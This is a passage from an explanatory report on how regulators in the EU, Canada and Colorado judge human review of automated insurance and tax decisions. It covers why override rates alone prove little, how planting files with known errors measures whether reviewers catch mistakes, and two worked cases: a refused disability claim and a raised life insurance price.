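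Checking for this can make it worse, because reviewers who know that their overrides are being counted may make fewer of them. The Dutch authority acknowledges this chilling effect and says that organisations can help prevent it by how they explain their monitoring. It would also help to check confirmed refusals as often as overrides, so that reviewers can't avoid questions by agreeing with the software.

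### Every file or a sample?

The regulators disagree about whether a person must review every case. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It is less keen on letting the system act first and correcting it afterwards, since the harm may be hard to reverse. AESIA's advice goes further than Article 14.

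The EDPS accepts sampling when reviewing every decision is impractical. It warns that a sample reveals mistakes only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of mistakes that affected them. In its checklist, the EDPS gives reviewing 10% of the logs as an example and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

These positions can be reconciled because the regulators are answering different questions. The ICO asks whether a particular decision was automated, and a refusal that no person saw was clearly automated. The EDPS asks how to find faults in a large system, and reviewing a sample can reveal them. An insurer that reviews one refusal in ten may have decent quality control, but the other nine are still automated and need a legal basis for automated decision-making.

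### What happened when a supervisor asked for proof

In March 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) put some of these questions to the Belastingdienst, the country's tax administration, about the tools that pick out tax returns for extra attention. The AP's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to its letter of 8 August, describes the answers. The administration was using more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for nearly 15%, and did not know whether there was any for a few others.

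The authority told the administration to find out whether the intervention was also meaningful, and did not accept the three-quarters figure as proof that it was. Meaningful intervention depended on employees' information, competence and willingness to go against the algorithm. The authority added that time pressure or a confusing system could turn a reviewed decision back into an automated one.

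In its response, the Belastingdienst listed the authority's concern that meaningful intervention was sometimes absent, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it. For a supervisor, the two situations are much the same, because the GDPR requires an organisation to show that it complies. An insurer that kept no record of what its reviewers did could also be unable to demonstrate meaningful intervention, even if they had worked carefully.

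The authority accepted that a tool may select taxpayers for ordinary checks without human review, because being selected does not usually affect them significantly. The same probably applies to software that sends an insurance claim to an investigator, as long as the investigator then makes a real decision and the claimant does not wait months for it.

### Why an override rate proves little by itself

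Override rates are popular because they are easy to calculate, but the Dutch authority treats them only as a starting point for further investigation. Simple arithmetic supports this approach.

Suppose that reviewers at each of two insurers overturn ten of the 1,000 refusals their software recommends, a rate of 1%. At the first insurer, the software made ten errors and the reviewers caught them all. At the second, it made 100 and the reviewers caught ten, so the insurer wrongly refused 90 people.

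The same difficulty arises in practice with VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The EDPS says this agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment was. The 95% figure alone can't establish whether they relied on the tool too much, because it doesn't show how many of the recommendations were right.

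### How planted cases separate the two insurers

Insurers can measure the missing number, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting files with recommendations they know are wrong. If each of the two insurers planted 40 such files, reviewers at the first should catch all 40 and those at the second about four.

Suppose a third insurer also has ten overrides in 1,000 refusals, and its reviewers catch 12 of the 40 planted files, or 30%. Because 40 files is a small sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45% (a 95% range). That range still excludes both the first insurer's perfect catch rate and the second insurer's 10%.

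The insurer can then estimate how many errors its reviewers missed. Independent experts should first reread the ten overrides to check that the reviewers were right. If all ten were justified, and reviewers catch 30% of errors, the software made about 33 errors (10 divided by 0.30) and the reviewers missed about 23 of them. With a catch rate of 45% they would have missed about 12, and with 18% about 46. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this range, because ten overrides is also a small sample.

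More planted files give a more precise answer:

| Planted files | Caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 40 | 12 | 18% to 45% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |

A test with ten files is almost useless, and one with 40 is enough to judge a department but not its individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share the 40 files, each sees four, and a reviewer who misses all four may have been unlucky. Managers who discipline staff based on these results would risk punishing some of them for bad luck.

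The result also depends on which faulty files the insurer plants. Reviewers will probably notice a refusal letter with the wrong patient's name, but that is weak evidence that they would notice a misread scan. Real refusals that patients later overturned on appeal, with the names and dates changed, would make a fairer test. Planting one file among every 50 real ones would keep the errors realistically rare, though the insurer would need 2,000 real files to plant all 40.

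Regulators differ on whether to plant errors during live work. The Dutch authority suggests recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs. The EDPS suggests introducing anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't harm the reviewers' performance or the people concerned. AESIA wants providers to offer a "forced error" mode but would allow it only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error.

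AESIA's worry is reasonable if the planted file belongs to a real claimant, since a reviewer who misses the error would then refuse a valid claim. Airport security avoids this problem by using fictional threats. According to the EDPS, software adds them to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they noticed. An insurer could likewise invent a claimant and stop the refusal letter before it goes out. This seems better than testing only in a separate environment, because reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

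### Two readings of an override

People who check reviewers tend to see overrides as a sign that the reviewer is paying attention, while people who check models, including the American bank regulators in 2011 and OSFI now, tend to think that many overrides suggest a poor model. The EDPS includes both views in one checklist. It proposes using override frequency to measure whether oversight is more than a formality, but also warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly is badly designed and should not be in use.

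Both readings can be right, because the number of overrides depends on both the model and the reviewer. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 recommended refusals if reviewers never reversed a correct one.

| | Alert reviewers, who catch 90% of errors | Inattentive reviewers, who catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, wrong in 1% of cases | 9 overrides, 1 error missed | 1 override, 9 errors missed |
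| Poor model, wrong in 10% of cases | 90 overrides, 10 errors missed | 10 overrides, 90 errors missed |

Ninety overrides mean that the model is poor and the reviewers are doing their job, so the insurer should repair the model. A single override could mean that the model is good, but with these reviewers it means that the review is failing. A poor model with inattentive reviewers is the most dangerous combination, yet it produces almost the same number of overrides as the safest, a good model with attentive reviewers.

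Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 9% to 1% in a year, the vendor may have fixed the software, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. An insurer could tell which by planting files with known errors every quarter. If reviewers still catch 90% of those errors, the software has improved.

A supervisor should therefore be wary of setting a target for how often reviewers override the software. If reviewers must override at least 5% of recommendations, they will find 5% to override, whether or not the software is wrong. A maximum would be no better, because it would give managers the same reason to discourage corrections that managers in the Polish job centres had.

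### First file: a refused disability claim

A roofer with a back injury claims on a disability policy that pays a monthly income to people who cannot work. The roofer bought the policy personally rather than through an employer, so in the United States ERISA does not apply. A language model reads the medical records and recommends refusing the claim on the grounds that the roofer could do office work. A claims handler confirms the recommendation after 50 seconds. The access log shows that the handler never opened the surgeon's report, in which the surgeon explains that the roofer cannot sit for more than 20 minutes.

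| Place | Main rule | Applies from | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 22 of the GDPR | May 2018 | Consider all the relevant data before the refusal, with authority to change it; otherwise the decision counts as automated |
| Canada outside Quebec | OSFI's Guideline E-23 | 1 May 2027 | Nothing in the individual case |
| Quebec | Section 12.1 of the privacy law | September 2023 | Hear the roofer's side on request, if software alone decided |
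| Colorado | SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge delays it | Carry out a meaningful review and reconsider the refusal, on request |

In the EU, the handler's 50-second review would probably count as token involvement. The refusal would then be an automated decision based on health data, so the insurer would need the roofer's explicit consent or a law that permits such decisions. Even after consenting, the roofer could demand that a person review the claim properly. The AI Act would not help the roofer, because the Commission's draft guidelines leave claims software off the list of high-risk uses.

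If the handler had read the surgeon's report and still agreed with the software, Article 22 would not apply, and the roofer would have to use the insurer's complaints procedure or go to court. The access log, which the insurer holds, would therefore be the most important document in the case.

In most of Canada, the log would matter much less. Once E-23 applies, an OSFI supervisor could ask who validated the language model and how the insurer monitors it, but E-23 would not require the handler to open the report. OSFI's July 2026 bulletin suggests human oversight of high-impact decisions as an option.

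A roofer in Quebec is better off. If Quebec's test for public bodies also applies to businesses, the handler's confirmation does not count as a human review. The roofer can then ask for the reasons and show the surgeon's report to an employee who can review the refusal. From May 2027, the roofer should also get an explanation under the AMF's guideline, even if the handler's review was real.

In Colorado, the roofer must rely on general claims law until the end of 2026. From January 2027 the new law should cover the refusal, assuming that a disability benefit counts as a consequential decision. The roofer would not need to prove that the handler's check was a formality, only that the software materially influenced the result. California's law on who may deny care would help little even if the roofer lived there, because the dispute is about ability to work, not whether a treatment is necessary.

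### Second file: a life insurance price that a model raised

A 45-year-old applies for 20 years of life cover. The standard price is 40 a month in local currency, but a machine learning model proposes 60 because the applicant takes beta blockers, which doctors often prescribe for heart disease. This applicant takes them to prevent migraines. An underwriter with authority to change the price sees only a risk score and approves the higher price. The mistake would cost the applicant an extra 4,800 over 20 years.

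| Place | Main rule | Applies from | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Be able to understand the price and set it aside, with suitable training, authority and support |
| Canada outside Quebec | OSFI's Guideline E-23 | 1 May 2027 | Nothing in the individual case |
| Quebec | Section 12.1 of the privacy law | September 2023 | Hear the applicant's side on request, if software alone set the price |
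| Quebec | AMF guideline on AI | 1 May 2027 | Speak to the applicant on request |
| Colorado | Governance rules for life insurers | 2023 | Look for unfair patterns across applicants |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge delays it | Review the price on request, if it counts as an adverse outcome |

The EU applicant has less protection than the roofer now but will have more once the AI Act's oversight duties apply. Article 22 of the GDPR covers an automated price only if its effect is significant enough, and an extra 20 a month may not qualify. The AI Act's duties apply whatever the amount, because pricing individuals' life insurance is on its high-risk list.

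From December 2027, an examiner could object that an underwriter who sees only a score cannot interpret it correctly. The provider would need to supply the main reasons for the price, and the insurer would need an underwriter who knows that beta blockers have several uses. But the underwriter might not have to look at this application unless the provider's instructions required it. The Act might not apply to the model if its provider had put it on the market before the deadline and left its design unchanged.

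In Canada, model validation under E-23 might catch the fault another way. If validators tested the model on people who take beta blockers for migraines, they could find that it overestimates those people's risk, and the insurer could correct the price for everyone in the group. That would be better than correcting a single file, but it depends on someone thinking of the test. In Quebec, the applicant could explain about the migraines if software alone had set the price. If the underwriter had really taken part in setting it, the applicant would have to wait for the AMF's guideline, and even then the person who answers might not be able to change the price.

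Testing under Colorado's rules for life insurers would probably miss the mistake, because people who take a particular medicine for migraines are not an obvious group to test for unfair discrimination. A review on request would suit this applicant better, since one sentence from a doctor could correct the price. But the applicant would first have to learn that the medicine was the reason. Colorado's new law requires companies to explain adverse outcomes, but the applicant might not learn this if the insurer wrote "prescription history" instead of naming the drug.
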